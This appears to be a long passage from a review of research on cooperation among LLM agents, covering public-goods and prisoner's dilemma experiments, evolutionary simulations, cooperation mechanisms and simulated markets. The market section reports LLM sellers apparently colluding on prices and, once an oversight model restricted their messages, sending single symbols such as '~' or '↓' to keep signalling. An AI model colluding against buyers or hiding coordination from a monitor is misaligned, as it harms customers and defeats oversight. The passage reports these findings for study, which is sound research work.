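Jung and colleagues conclude that resilient cooperators help only among reasoning models. This pattern is tentative, because one group had three models and the other had two, and one of the three barely changed. They also traced some of the reasoning models' defections to calculating only one round ahead. When Qwen agents were reminded that the best move in a single round may not give the highest total, they cooperated more, and more steadily.

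Even the gains may reflect reciprocity towards the planted cooperators rather than the spread of cooperation. The two planted cooperators make up half of an ordinary agent's partners, so Qwen agents could gain 14 points overall by cooperating 28 points more with them and no more than before with each other. Jung and colleagues don't report cooperation separately for the two kinds of match.

The planted agents weren't fully committed either, since they were prompted to be resilient rather than programmed to always cooperate. With every model, they cooperated less in the mixed group than in a group made up entirely of such agents, by 3.5 points for Qwen and 23.5 for Gemma.

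Llama 3.1 8B cooperated less alongside silent cooperators and much more with a seed that argued for cooperation. The games differ in too many ways to attribute the difference to the arguments alone, but the model can evidently respond to reasons even though it takes advantage of generous partners.

A small number of defectors can also lower cooperation. In *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) put persistent defectors (five by default) into a population of 104 agents and ran five rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation fell from 95.4% to 83.0% on GPT-5.5 and from 77.9% to 65.4% on GLM-4.7. The lower rates include the defectors' own choices. If five agents always defected and everyone played equally often, the ordinary agents' cooperation rate fell by about 8 points on GPT-5.5 and 9 on GLM-4.7.

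Some of that remainder is retaliation. About one partner in twenty is a defector, so refusing to cooperate with defectors would lower cooperation by up to 5 percentage points. The other 4 or 5 points, perhaps, are reduced cooperation among agents that had not harmed each other, and only this part should be called contagion. Chen and colleagues stress the disproportionate effect of a few extreme agents. That effect occurs in this game, but how much cooperation survived depended on the model. The GPT-5.5 and GLM-4.7 populations still cooperated in most of their moves. A DeepSeek-V4-Flash population earned an average of only 1.54 points per move, over 30% less than without defectors. Under the standard payoffs, this means it cooperated in at most about 27% of moves.

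### When a majority pulls a defector into line

Agents from different companies behave differently, so a mixed group has minorities that nobody planted. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* tests six model families in a public-goods game with five agents, 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. It counts any contribution as cooperation, so the cooperation rate can be high even when contributions are small.

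In groups where all agents came from one model family and could not send messages, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o agents nearly always contributed something, usually half their tokens. Grok 3 agents contributed in 16% of rounds, and Qwen Plus agents never did. When agents could send messages, the rate rose to 95% for Grok groups, and to 62% for Qwen groups, with an average gift of 5.7 tokens. Agents in all the mixed groups below could send messages, so 62% is the better baseline for Qwen.

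Each of the six mixed groups leaves out one family. With an elected manager, all of them cooperated in 99% or 100% of cases, and Qwen agents gave an average of 19 tokens. The table shows what happened without a manager, in two trials per group:

| Group | Usual defectors in it | Cooperation | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude agents and one Qwen | Qwen | 99.5% | 19.5 |
| All families except Qwen | Grok | 99.5% | 18.2 |
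| All except Gemini | Qwen and Grok | 90.0% | 12.5 |
| All except DeepSeek | Qwen and Grok | 86.5% | 12.9 |
| All except Grok | Qwen | 85.5% | 17.1 |
| All except GPT-4o | Qwen and Grok | 84.0% | 16.8 |
| All except Claude | Qwen and Grok | 80.5% | 12.9 |

The paper concludes that a majority can keep one defector cooperating but not two. In every unmanaged group with both Qwen and Grok, both drifted towards contributing nothing by round 20. Yet the group without Grok still fell to 85.5%, with Qwen as its only defector. If the other four members contributed every time, Qwen contributed in only about a quarter of rounds. A single defector cooperated among four Claude agents, which gave nearly everything, but mostly didn't among four different models. The majority's generosity or unanimity may therefore matter more than the number of defectors, though with only two trials per group, it's difficult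 to say which.

The elected manager sees everyone's contributions and can spend up to 10 tokens on punishment, each of which takes 3 from its target. An agent that withholds all 20 tokens gains 13.6. The manager can cancel that gain with 5 tokens, so its budget is just enough for two free-riders. If the punishment turns a free-rider into a full contributor, the manager's share of the pot grows by 6.4 tokens a round, which more than makes up for the 5 tokens in the next round. Making punishment one agent's job therefore avoids the second-order dilemma, because that agent gains from punishing.

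Managers may not need to use these powers. In other groups, a permanent manager from one family supervised four workers from another, and the results record no punishments or rewards. Qwen workers contributed in 91% to 95% of rounds under Claude, Grok or GPT-4o, compared with 56% to 76% under a Qwen manager. The possibility of punishment, or just the manager's messages and example, seems to have been enough to raise contributions.

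Groups rarely replaced their manager in elections. Mixed groups did so in 4 of 48 elections and single-family groups in none of 27. Paying the manager a salary led three models to start trading favours for votes, though they had never offered private deals before.

### When generosity lets others do less

The model families in that study are no longer the strongest available. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) placed five newer models in one game: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, and one open-source model each from the GLM, DeepSeek and Qwen families. The agents move around a map and can see what others nearby are doing but can't exchange messages. In one version, they earn points by picking apples, which grow only if somebody spends time cleaning a river.

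Claude's share of the cleaning grew over five trials, while the DeepSeek and Qwen agents almost stopped cleaning. Claude's agent wrote in its notes, "D never cleans," but carried on. Its cleaning provided the public good and, if anything, made it less necessary for the others to contribute. The mixed team picked more apples than any single-model team except Claude's, but Claude earned far less than it did among its own copies, and the agents that cleaned least gained the most.

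In the other version, apples grow back only while enough remain on nearby trees, so everyone gains from restraint. Claude noted that the apples it left mostly went to others, and it began to pick as fast as they did. The mixed team stripped the orchard as quickly as teams of the weaker models. Guo and colleagues used only three maps for each game, but the contrast with the river game makes sense, because one agent can clean a river for all five, while the apples it leaves unpicked can be taken by the other four.

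Differences in memory can also divide a group of agents. In three-player public-goods games, *The Memory Curse* mixed agents that saw the last 2 rounds with agents that saw the last 80. A short-memory agent kept trying to sustain cooperation even when both its partners had long memories. Gupta and colleagues, who mixed altruistic and selfish mottos in their fishing groups, suggest that LLM agents hold on to the norm they start with because they revise it from what they read instead of copying a better strategy outright. This persistence helps a generous minority last, but it also makes the selfish agents around it hard to convert.

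The main results differ most in how the minority makes contact:

| Study | Minority | Contact | Game | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 1 or 2 programs in 10 | Contributions only | Public goods | One halts the decline, two reverse it |
| *You Only Align Once* | 1 trained seed in 5 | Speeches to the team, then a vote | Red-Black Game | Cooperation rises from 24.8% to 62.2% |
| *You Only Align Once* | 1 trained seed in 15 | Speeches to the team, then a vote | Red-Black Game | From 52% and 60% to 100% and 98% |
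| *You Only Align Once* | 50 trained seeds in 100 | Private talks in pairs | Trading world | Success between unmodified agents rises from 34.8% to 38.2% |
| Jung and colleagues | 2 prompted cooperators in 5 | Moves only, in pairs | Prisoner's dilemma | From +14 to −12 points, depending on the model |
| Chen and colleagues | 5 prompted defectors in 104 | Repeated play in pairs | Prisoner's dilemma | Falls by about 12 points on two models, defectors included |
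| *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* | 1 Qwen among 4 Claude agents | Public and private messages | Public goods | Qwen contributes almost fully |
| Guo and colleagues | 1 Claude among 4 other models | Sight of nearby agents | River cleaning | River stays clean at Claude's expense |
| Guo and colleagues | 1 Claude among 4 other models | Sight of nearby agents | Shared orchard | Claude abandons restraint |

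The effects are largest when one speaker addresses a whole team that then acts as a unit. When each agent makes its own choice and pays for it, a generous minority has a smaller effect or none. The exception is the single Qwen agent among four Claude agents, where the generous Claude agents were the majority.

### After the minority leaves

Two of the studies remove the planted agents and see what remains. They appear to disagree. Hu and colleagues found no significant overall effect of past exposure to planted givers, while teams in *You Only Align Once* stayed far more cooperative than unmodified teams usually are. But the tests take away different things:

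| | Hu and colleagues | *You Only Align Once* |
|---|---|---|
| Who moves | Each agent goes to a group of strangers | The seeds leave and unmodified agents replace them |
| What agents can still read | Their own summary of their beliefs | The record of the team's earlier rounds |
| What they play next | A single round | More rounds of the same game |
| Who bears the loss from cooperating | The agent that gives | The whole team |
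| Result | No significant main effect of one or two planted givers | 92.6% falls to 64.3% after one seed leaves, 98.1% to 69.0% after two, 100% to 82.5% after three |

In the test with strangers, how much agents gave depended much more on their model than on their past. DeepSeek agents gave about 4 of their 10 tokens, Gemini agents much more and GPT-4.1 agents very little. Hu and colleagues take the missing effect of past experience as a sign that the agents had complied with their surroundings without adopting a norm. But a conditional cooperator would behave the same way, because it has no reason to expect nine strangers to be as generous as a group with two members that always give. It can give less without any change in its principles.

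The one exception was that GPT-4.1 agents gave about 2 tokens more to strangers if they had been in a group with two planted givers and visible contributions. The scrutiny was over by then, so the extra giving is better evidence of a lasting effect than of a strategic mask worn under scrutiny, which is what Hu and colleagues call it. But it is only one significant interaction among many that they could have found.

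The evidence for persistence in the Red-Black Game is also limited, because seeds were removed only after a team had reached stable, high cooperation, which excludes teams that the seeds had failed to make cooperative. The researchers compare the 82.5% with 24.8% for teams that never met a seed, but that baseline covers only versions of the game left out of training, while the removal test also includes versions used in training. Cooperation persisted almost perfectly in a version about sharing vaccines, where unmodified Qwen teams had already scored 138 out of a possible 150 points in an earlier test. It also persisted in a version about publishing AI safety research, where unmodified teams had scored −42, so the model's defaults can't fully explain the persistence.

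The seeds' influence probably lasted through the written record. The program deletes each round's discussion before the next begins, so the remaining agents have no memory of what the seeds said. They have the same weights as the newcomers and read the same history of results. The results fit this explanation, because teams that lost three seeds kept the most cooperation, though only two of their five members had ever met a seed, while teams that lost one seed kept the least, though four of the five had met it. The three-seed teams had a record of unbroken cooperation, unlike the one-seed teams.

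On this reading, the two studies agree fairly well. Agents keep cooperating while they can read that their group has cooperated, and largely stop when they move somewhere that this record doesn't describe. The seed study proposes a fresh game among agents that once met a seed. In its current design, those agents would carry nothing over from the earlier game, so they would need to keep notes, as Hu and colleagues' agents did. Some would also have to play with each other and some with strangers, to distinguish a change in what they want from a change in what they expect.

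## Simulations of selection over generations

Selection changes a group by replacing its low-scoring agents, whereas a planted cooperator can change it only if other agents respond. Researchers have simulated selection over many generations to find out whether generous agents last or lose out to agents that exploit them.

### Ten generations of the donor game

Vallinder and Hughes ran an early experiment of this kind in December 2024. In each generation, 12 agents played the donor game for 12 rounds, and the six with the highest scores survived. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and scores, wrote their own strategies, and joined the survivors for the next game. Vallinder and Hughes did five runs each with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o, and each run lasted ten generations. Much stronger models have since replaced all three.

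Vallinder and Hughes measure cooperation by average final wealth, which greatly magnifies small differences in generosity because every gift doubles in value and agents alternate between giving and receiving. If everyone always gives everything, six agents hold 30 units after the first round and six hold nothing. The holdings then double each round as they change hands, so after round 12 half the agents have 30 × 2¹¹ = 61,440 units and half have 0, an average of 30,720. If everyone gives half instead, the average is only about 394, and at 60% it is about 931.

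The same arithmetic gives an advantage to whoever receives last. Each generation therefore plays the game twice, so that every agent receives last once, and selection uses each agent's average score from the two games.

A population's wealth doesn't help its generous agents survive, because agents compete for survival within their own population. If every other agent gave half regardless of reputation, an agent that gave nothing would finish with roughly twice as much as the others. Generous agents can last only if donors give less to those that gave little. The rule that no pair meets twice can't have held throughout, since each agent plays 12 rounds and has only 11 possible partners. But the prompt doesn't include an agent's own past meetings, so direct reciprocity is unlikely to explain the results.

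### Why some Claude populations succeeded

Claude societies grew more generous on average, Gemini societies changed little, and GPT-4o societies became less generous in all five runs. In each model's best run, average giving rose by 4.35% per generation for Claude and 1.23% for Gemini, and fell by 1.65% for GPT-4o. One first-generation GPT-4o agent planned to open with a gift of 20%, and one in the tenth generation with 6%. The corresponding figures for two Claude agents were 40% and 62%.

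Two of the five Claude runs failed. Their agents gave an average of 44% and 47% in the first generation, compared with 50%, 53% and 54% in the runs that succeeded. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a society needs some minimum of early generosity to avoid mutual defection. The theory of reputation also predicts a tipping point, but five runs can't establish one. If early generosity had no influence, the two failed runs would still have the two lowest averages one time in ten. The first-generation averages also cover all 12 rounds, so they include the agents' reactions to one another. Distrustful strategies could lower giving in the first generation and in later ones without any threshold. To find a threshold, researchers would have to set the opening strategies and run many simulations at each starting level of generosity.

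Information about reputation affected the results. When donors saw only the recipient's last gift, and not what earlier partners in the chain had given, Claude's improvement was smaller and Gemini's disappeared.

In another version, donors could also punish recipients by spending units to take away twice as many. Claude's average wealth rose somewhat, Gemini's fell sharply, and GPT-4o's hardly changed. Gemini agents punished in 14.29% of encounters, GPT-4o agents in 1.65%, and Claude agents in 0.06%. Five runs contain 7,200 encounters, counting both games in each generation, so Claude agents punished about four times in total, too few to have disciplined free-riders in five populations. The threat of punishment may have been enough, since agents read in the prompt that others can punish them, or the Claude runs may have gone better by chance.

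### Selection or generous newcomers

Giving can rise over generations because generous agents survive more often, or because new agents write more generous strategies than the ones they read. Suppose half the agents survive each generation at random, and the newcomers who replace the rest always give 8 percentage points more than the survivors. Average giving then rises by 4 points per generation, even though selection does not favour generosity.

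Vallinder and Hughes raise this possibility themselves. New Claude agents often gave more than the survivors, while new GPT-4o agents often gave less. In the best Claude run, selection favoured the more generous agents in six of ten generations, about what chance would produce. The growing complexity of the strategies isn't strong evidence of selection either. For example, one tenth-generation Claude strategy calls for giving more in the last 14% of rounds, though agents never learn how many rounds there are.

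Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) add the missing comparison in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, an experiment about arithmetic rather than generosity. Twenty agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 solve the same problem in each of 25 rounds. They differ only in their system prompts and never learn the market's rules or how they performed.

Every answer earns 100 units. In one market, a wrong answer costs 500, so an agent needs 80% accuracy to break even. In the other, each token of output costs 1 unit, so an agent breaks even at 100 tokens. When an agent goes bankrupt, a language model rewrites the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents to create a replacement. In the condition without selection, the program removes two random agents per round and rewrites the prompts of random others. The table shows averages over ten runs:

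| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37%, 94% | 312, 443 |
| Output costs money | 37%, 10% | 309, 160 |
| No selection | 38%, 67% | 310, 383 |

Without selection, accuracy rose by 29 points, about half the 57-point rise in the market that penalised mistakes. Ten runs are too few to rule out chance as the cause of this drift, but without the control, researchers would have attributed the whole 57-point rise to selection. By comparing the markets with the control, Pilgrim and colleagues could attribute three of the four market changes to selection, all except the longer answers in the market that penalised mistakes. Researchers could apply the same control to the donor game by keeping six random agents in each generation instead of the six richest.

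The market that charged for output also shows that selection can damage a trait that has no price. Agents that wrote less made more mistakes, so selecting for short answers cut accuracy to 10%. Generosity could decline in the same way if, for example, generous agents deliberated longer and users preferred cheaper agents. In eight of the ten runs of this market, the whole final population descended from one original agent, so anything else in that agent's prompt could have spread along with its brevity.

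### Strategies written in advance

Long simulations are expensive when LLMs play every round live. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) avoided this by asking ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which ChatGPT-4o then turned into Python programs. For each model and style of prompt, they collected 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies.

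They then put these attitudes into competition with a Moran process, a standard model of selection in small populations:

1. Start with 12 players, each with one attitude.
2. Let every player meet every other for 1,000 rounds, drawing a random strategy of its attitude for each match, and add up its points.
3. Choose one player to copy, with a probability proportional to its points, and let the copy replace a player picked at random.
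4. Repeat until all 12 players have the same attitude.

An attitude that disappears never returns. If points made no difference, each attitude would take over with a probability equal to its starting share, so results have to be compared with that figure. With the basic prompt, ChatGPT-4o's strategies earned the following points per round:

| Opponent | Aggressive player earns | Cooperative player earns | Neutral player earns |
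|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1.81 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| Cooperative | 2.09 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| Neutral | 2.26 | 2.99 | 2.99 |

In a population with four players of each attitude, aggressive players average 2.08 points, while cooperative and neutral players average 2.47. The next player to be copied is therefore aggressive 30% of the time instead of 33%. This small disadvantage accumulates, and aggression took over in only 14% of runs. With eight aggressive players, two cooperative and two neutral, all three attitudes average 1.94 points, so selection favours none of them. Aggression took over in 66% of these runs, close to its starting share of 67%. With even fewer cooperators, aggression would have the advantage. Claude's cooperative strategies conceded less to aggressive ones, so aggression took over in only 36% of its runs that started with eight aggressive players.

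Agents with either of the two non-aggressive attitudes start by cooperating, cooperate most of the time, and retaliate against defection. The two groups behave so similarly that chance largely determines which one wins.

### Newer models and mistakes

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, using 500 runs per condition instead of 100. *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) added four Chinese models and had GPT-5.4 Mini convert all their strategies into code, so that differences in coding skill could not affect the comparison. The table shows how often aggression took over with the basic prompt. In the columns with errors, each move had a 10% chance of being reversed.

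| Model | Equal start | Equal start, errors | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 14% | 16% | 66% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 15% | 36% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| Qwen3-Max | 1% | 44% | 19% | 77% |
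| Kimi K2.5 | 2% | 28% | 17% | 59% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8% | 35% | 45% | 72% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9% | 42% | 37% | 75% |
| If points made no difference | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |

Without errors, cooperation usually recovers even from an aggressive majority. Errors remove most of cooperation's advantage, because strategies that retaliate also punish accidents. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperative strategies met one another, errors cut their earnings from 2.99 points per round to 2.07. Willis, Du and colleagues also suggest that errors partly hide mild aggression, since a partner can't tell it from a mistake.

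In the two papers by Zúñiga Bolívar, the cooperative attitude won more runs than either of the others in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt for the Western models, and in 6 of 12 for the Chinese ones. This difference means little, because most of the close results were between cooperative and neutral strategies. Having another model convert a tenth of the Chinese models' strategies raised their count from 6 to 9. The rate of aggressive takeovers is more informative. With the basic prompt and an equal start, it averaged 5% in both groups of models, with larger differences between individual laboratories.

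A takeover by aggressive strategies doesn't always lead to low payoffs. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 first criticised and rewrote its strategies, aggressive ones won 23% of runs from an equal start, up from 2% without this step. But two of the rewritten aggressive strategies earned about 2.4 points per round against each other, compared with 1.0 for the originals, because they cooperated much more. They still counted as aggressive because the label depends only on what the researchers asked the model to write.

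### Groups of four and groups of 64

In a two-player match, each player can retaliate against the other. In a larger group, agents that learn only how many members contributed cannot direct retaliation at those who didn't. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied this case with 512 simulated users, each with a model and an instruction to be either "Collective" or "Selfish". The models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, again wrote their strategies in advance.

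In each of 2,000 generations, the users' agents play several 20-round games in random groups of 4 or 64. Each user then compares earnings with another user chosen at random, and is more likely to copy that user's model and instruction if that user earned more. Occasional random changes keep every option available. The agents play a public-goods game, a game in which half the group must contribute to prevent a disaster, and a game in which they harvest a resource that regrows. Welfare runs from 0% for the worst possible group total to 100% for the best.

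| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Disaster prevention | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Selfish instructions dominated every game in groups of 64, and welfare collapsed. Willis, Zhao and colleagues conclude that groups of four partly rescued cooperation in the public-goods and shared-resource games. That is a fair description of welfare, but selection still worked against Collective users in the public-goods game, though less strongly than in groups of 64. They made up 40% of users, whereas random copying and changes would leave about 50% if earnings had no influence.

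The researchers attribute the rescue to group selection. Small random groups vary more in composition than large ones, so some consist mostly of cooperators and do very well. If half the users are Collective, 31% of groups of four are at least three-quarters Collective, compared with about one in 26,000 groups of 64. But raising the number of games per generation from 4 to 16 hardly changed the results, and averaging each user's earnings over more games should have weakened the effect if lucky groupings were the main cause.

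Reciprocity may explain more. The pot doubles contributions, so in a group of *n* an agent gets back 2/*n* of each unit it contributes and loses the rest. Every other agent that contributes because of its example returns another 2/*n*. To break even, an agent must bring about

*n*/2 − 1

contributions by others, which is 1 in a group of four and 31 in a group of 64. Many of the strategies contribute only if enough others did so in the previous round, so one agent can plausibly influence another in a small group, but hardly ever 31 others in a large one. The experiment doesn't separate this loss of influence from the direct cost of contributing, which rises from 0.5 to 0.97 units as the group grows. A version that raised the multiplier along with group size would help to do so.

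The instructions also don't fully predict behaviour. When Willis, Zhao and colleagues made copying depend more strongly on earnings, the share of Collective users in small groups sharing a resource fell from 56% to 12%, yet welfare rose from 91% to 94%. Most users had switched to Gemini's Selfish strategies, which limited their harvests in groups of four.

These results are compatible with the cooperative outcomes of the Moran simulations, though Zúñiga Bolívar notes an apparent tension. GPT-5.4 Mini appears in both. Its aggressive strategies rarely won in pairs, where a partner could respond to them directly, but its Selfish strategies took over most populations playing the public-goods game in groups of 64.

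### Mechanisms that make cooperation pay

*CoopEval*, from April 2026, tests whether changes to the rules can reverse the direction of selection. Six models play four social dilemmas in every possible combination. The researchers then apply the replicator equation for 1,000 steps, so that models with higher payoffs become more common. The scores below are averages over the four games, where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 the payoff if everyone cooperates:

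| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with the same partners | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, with the records of past partners | 0.23 | – |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

A mediator is a program that plays for any agent that hands over its decision. In *CoopEval*'s prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 2 points each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a lone defector earns 3 while its partner gets 0. Suppose the mediator cooperates if both players delegate and defects otherwise. Delegating then earns 2 points with a partner that also delegates and 1 with a partner that defects, while defecting earns 1 in both cases. An agent can therefore delegate without risk of exploitation.

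Contracts change the payoffs directly. If a lone defector must give its partner 2 points, it ends up with 1 instead of 3, and the cooperator gets 2 instead of 0. Cooperating then earns more whatever the other player does. The agents had to design the contracts and mediators themselves and vote on the proposals. One good proposal was often enough for the whole group.

Reputation helped much less, even though the researchers prove that it too can sustain full cooperation. The same models cooperated far more when they kept the same partners, so the low cooperation came from changing partners rather than the mix of models. Agents cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record, which gives agents no reason to build a good reputation. The records of past partners made no clear difference here, unlike in Vallinder and Hughes's donor game. The researchers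 couldn't apply the replicator equation to reputation, because an agent's results there depend on a changing series of partners and can't be split into separate match-ups.

Selection also changes the ranking of the models. Under contracts in the public-goods game, Qwen3-30B had the second-highest payoff when the models were equally common but the second-lowest after selection, because the mix of models that had suited it was gone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was sometimes too accommodating to defectors under contracts, and its average score across the four games rose from 0.56 to 0.80 as the occasional defectors, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, became rarer. A ranking from a mixed population may therefore be a poor guide to which model users will eventually prefer.

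GPT-4o's share of the population shrank both with and without a mechanism. Without one, it was the only model that still cooperated regularly, and the others exploited it. With a mediator, it often failed to delegate even when that was its best choice. No model learned anything during the 1,000 steps, so the near-perfect scores after selection partly reflect the removal of models that used the rules badly. Cooperation might not survive the arrival of a new model that is better at exploiting others.

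### When giving survives selection

An agent gains immediately by withholding, so selection favours generosity only when giving returns more than the agent gives up. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma of the Moran simulations, an agent that defects against a cooperator gains 2 points. If its partner then stops cooperating, the agent loses 2 points in every later round, so it is worse off after two rounds of retaliation. Errors weaken the link between how an agent behaves and how others treat it, and large anonymous groups almost eliminate it. A contract restores the link without requiring agents to remember past behaviour.

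The outcome also depends on whom an agent competes with. Vallinder and Hughes compare agents only within one society, where a free-rider can outlast its neighbours while making them all poorer. If users abandoned whole societies of agents for richer ones, the generous Claude societies would displace the GPT-4o societies, even if free-riders did well within each society.

Free-riders also do worse when they endanger one another. In the survival simulations of *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), selfish agents fared badly in every setting, while agents that helped everyone or returned help survived most reliably. When resources were scarce, selfish agents occasionally killed one another in pre-emptive attacks. Public-goods games lack this risk because the worst one free-rider can do to another is contribute nothing.

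## Trade: simulated markets and agents observed in use

In most of the games so far, a group that cooperates harms nobody outside it. Sellers in a market, however, can cooperate at the buyers' expense. Each seller could win sales by undercutting its rivals, but all of them may earn more if they all keep their prices high. This is a social dilemma for the sellers, and if they solve it, the buyers pay higher prices. Delivering what one promised, as the trained traders in Sugarscape mostly did, is therefore only part of fair dealing.

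### Sellers that can message one another

In a continuous double auction, the format of most large stock exchanges, buyers post bids and sellers post asks. Both sides can revise their offers at any time, and a trade occurs when a bid reaches an ask. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) simulated such a market with five LLM buyers and five LLM sellers of an unnamed metal. Each lot costs a seller $80 and is worth $100 to a buyer, and each agent can trade one lot in each of 30 rounds. At the end of a round, the program matches the highest bids with the lowest asks and sets the price halfway between them, so a bid of $94 and an ask of $92 lead to a trade at $93.

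Every trade creates a gain of $20, which the price divides between buyer and seller. Five lots are for sale and five buyers each want one at any price between $80 and $100, so every price in that range balances supply and demand. Agrawal and colleagues call $90 the competitive price and treat higher prices as one sign of collusion, but $90 is just the price that splits the gain equally.

The table shows averages for sellers running on GPT-4.1. The last two columns are rough estimates, obtained by dividing the sellers' profit by their average margin per trade.

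| Condition | Average price | Sellers' total profit | Trades, out of 150 | Buyers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | 79 | $980 |
| Messages between sellers | $90.52 | $451 | 43 | $410 |
| Messages and oversight | $86.24 | $365 | 58 | $800 |
| Messages and pressure for profit | $96.26 | $378 | 23 | $90 |
| Messages, oversight and pressure | $96.16 | $450 | 28 | $110 |

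Sellers that could message one another asked for more than $90 on average, and their asks grew more alike over time, as we would expect from a cartel. The effect on completed trades is less certain, because the 95% confidence intervals for the two average trade prices overlap, and those for profit overlap even more.

It is also unclear whether changing the model made a difference. In a separate comparison, GPT-4.1 sellers averaged $91.44, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers $88.63 and a mixture of the two $89.37, again with overlapping intervals. Claude sellers more often lowered their asks to secure a trade.

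In the oversight condition, another model rated the sellers' messages for collusion. Once it gave the highest rating, the program limited all messages to five characters. Some sellers then sent single symbols such as "~" or "↓", apparently to suggest holding or lowering prices, but average prices still fell.

Oversight had almost no effect when the sellers also read a message from their chief executive, who threatened to decommission agents that failed to keep healthy margins. The message also said management was tracking the average price of each agent's completed trades. An agent could raise that average by waiting for a high price, without cooperating with anyone, so the jump to $96 is stronger evidence of the goal's effect than of collusion.

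If sellers raise the price from $90 to $96 and still sell five lots, they gain $30 and the buyers lose $30. A researcher who counted only how often sellers supported one another would record this as successful cooperation. In the simulations, high prices also prevented trades, which left both sides with nothing, as demanding too much can in the ultimatum game. By the estimates above, buyers and sellers together gained about $1,590 without messages and $470 under pressure, out of a possible $3,000.

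### Whether LLM traders find the competitive price

Calling a high price collusive assumes that honest traders would have reached a lower one. Human traders usually do in double auctions, as the economist Vernon Smith showed in 1962. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated one of Smith's experiments with 11 LLM buyers and 11 LLM sellers that couldn't exchange messages. Each trader had a private price limit between $0.75 and $3.25. The limits on each side were 25 cents apart, so supply equaled demand at $2.00 and six trades per round.

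At each turn, the program picks an agent at random, which may post an offer that improves on the best one from its side. If the offer reaches the best one from the other side, the agent trades immediately. A round lasts up to 300 turns. The table shows the fifth and last round, averaged over ten runs for each model. The human figures seem to come from a single session.

| Traders | Trades | Average price | Typical distance from $2.00 | Share of possible gains achieved |
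|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6 | $2.03 | 3.5% | – |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 11.7% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 15.6% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | 28.1% | 72% |

None of the LLM markets fully converged, though those with the smallest model came closest. Most offers improved on the previous one by one cent. GPT-5.4 agents usually waited until the gap between bids and asks had almost closed, and many rounds ended before they could trade, so longer rounds might have produced more trades.

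In the GPT-5.4 markets, the side that made the first offer also gained an advantage. When a seller opened, for example, the first buyer to respond nearly always bid its own limit, offering to give up its entire gain. The pattern partly reversed with GPT-5.4 mini, and in some runs the side that opened offered to give up its gain. An advantage that depends on which side opens can arise without a norm or an agreement.

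Struski and colleagues warn against inferring collusion from high prices or one-cent undercutting, since both can occur without it. Their warning applies to Agrawal and colleagues' use of $90 as a benchmark. It applies less to the comparison between sellers with and without messages, because both groups use the same model and share its bargaining habits.

### Price wars and false identities

Sellers can also fail to cooperate enough to stay in business. Karten, Crow and Jin (2026), in *Agent Bazaar*, put five LLM firms in a market with 50 simulated customers for 365 days. Each unit costs a firm $1, and each firm also pays $2 a day in overhead. Customers look at a few randomly chosen firms and buy from the cheapest. When they compared three firms, the outcome depended heavily on the model:

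| Model | Firms that went bankrupt | Final price relative to unit cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 1.9 times |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 3.7 times |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 3.4 times |

In the GPT and Gemini markets, firms undercut one another until most had failed. The survivors then charged more than three times the unit cost, so customers benefited only during the price war. These results come from three runs per model.

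Karten and colleagues then prompted some firms to keep their prices above cost. When three of the five firms had this prompt, more than 80% of firms in the Gemini and GPT markets still went bankrupt, because the other two still undercut the majority and customers moved to them. In the Gemini market, bankruptcies fell to 7% only when all five firms had the prompt. When customers could compare all five prices, at least 65% of firms failed on every model, even if all five had the prompt.

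Training worked better. Karten and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make rewarded behaviour more likely, on Qwen 3.5 9B. As they trained the restrained firms, the survival rate of their untrained competitors rose from 0% to 68%. These competitors, which ran on a fixed copy of the original model, benefited from facing fewer rivals that cut prices, much as free-riders benefit from a public good.

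The training also shows that restraint can come close to cartel behavior. The prompt for restrained firms includes "DO NOT FOLLOW THEM DOWN. Hold your price", which a cartel might also tell its members. Holding a price can keep sellers in business, but prices settled near $2 after training, which seems to be more than the firms needed. If about 30 customers a day buy one unit each and divide evenly among the five firms, a firm can cover its overhead by charging about $1.33.

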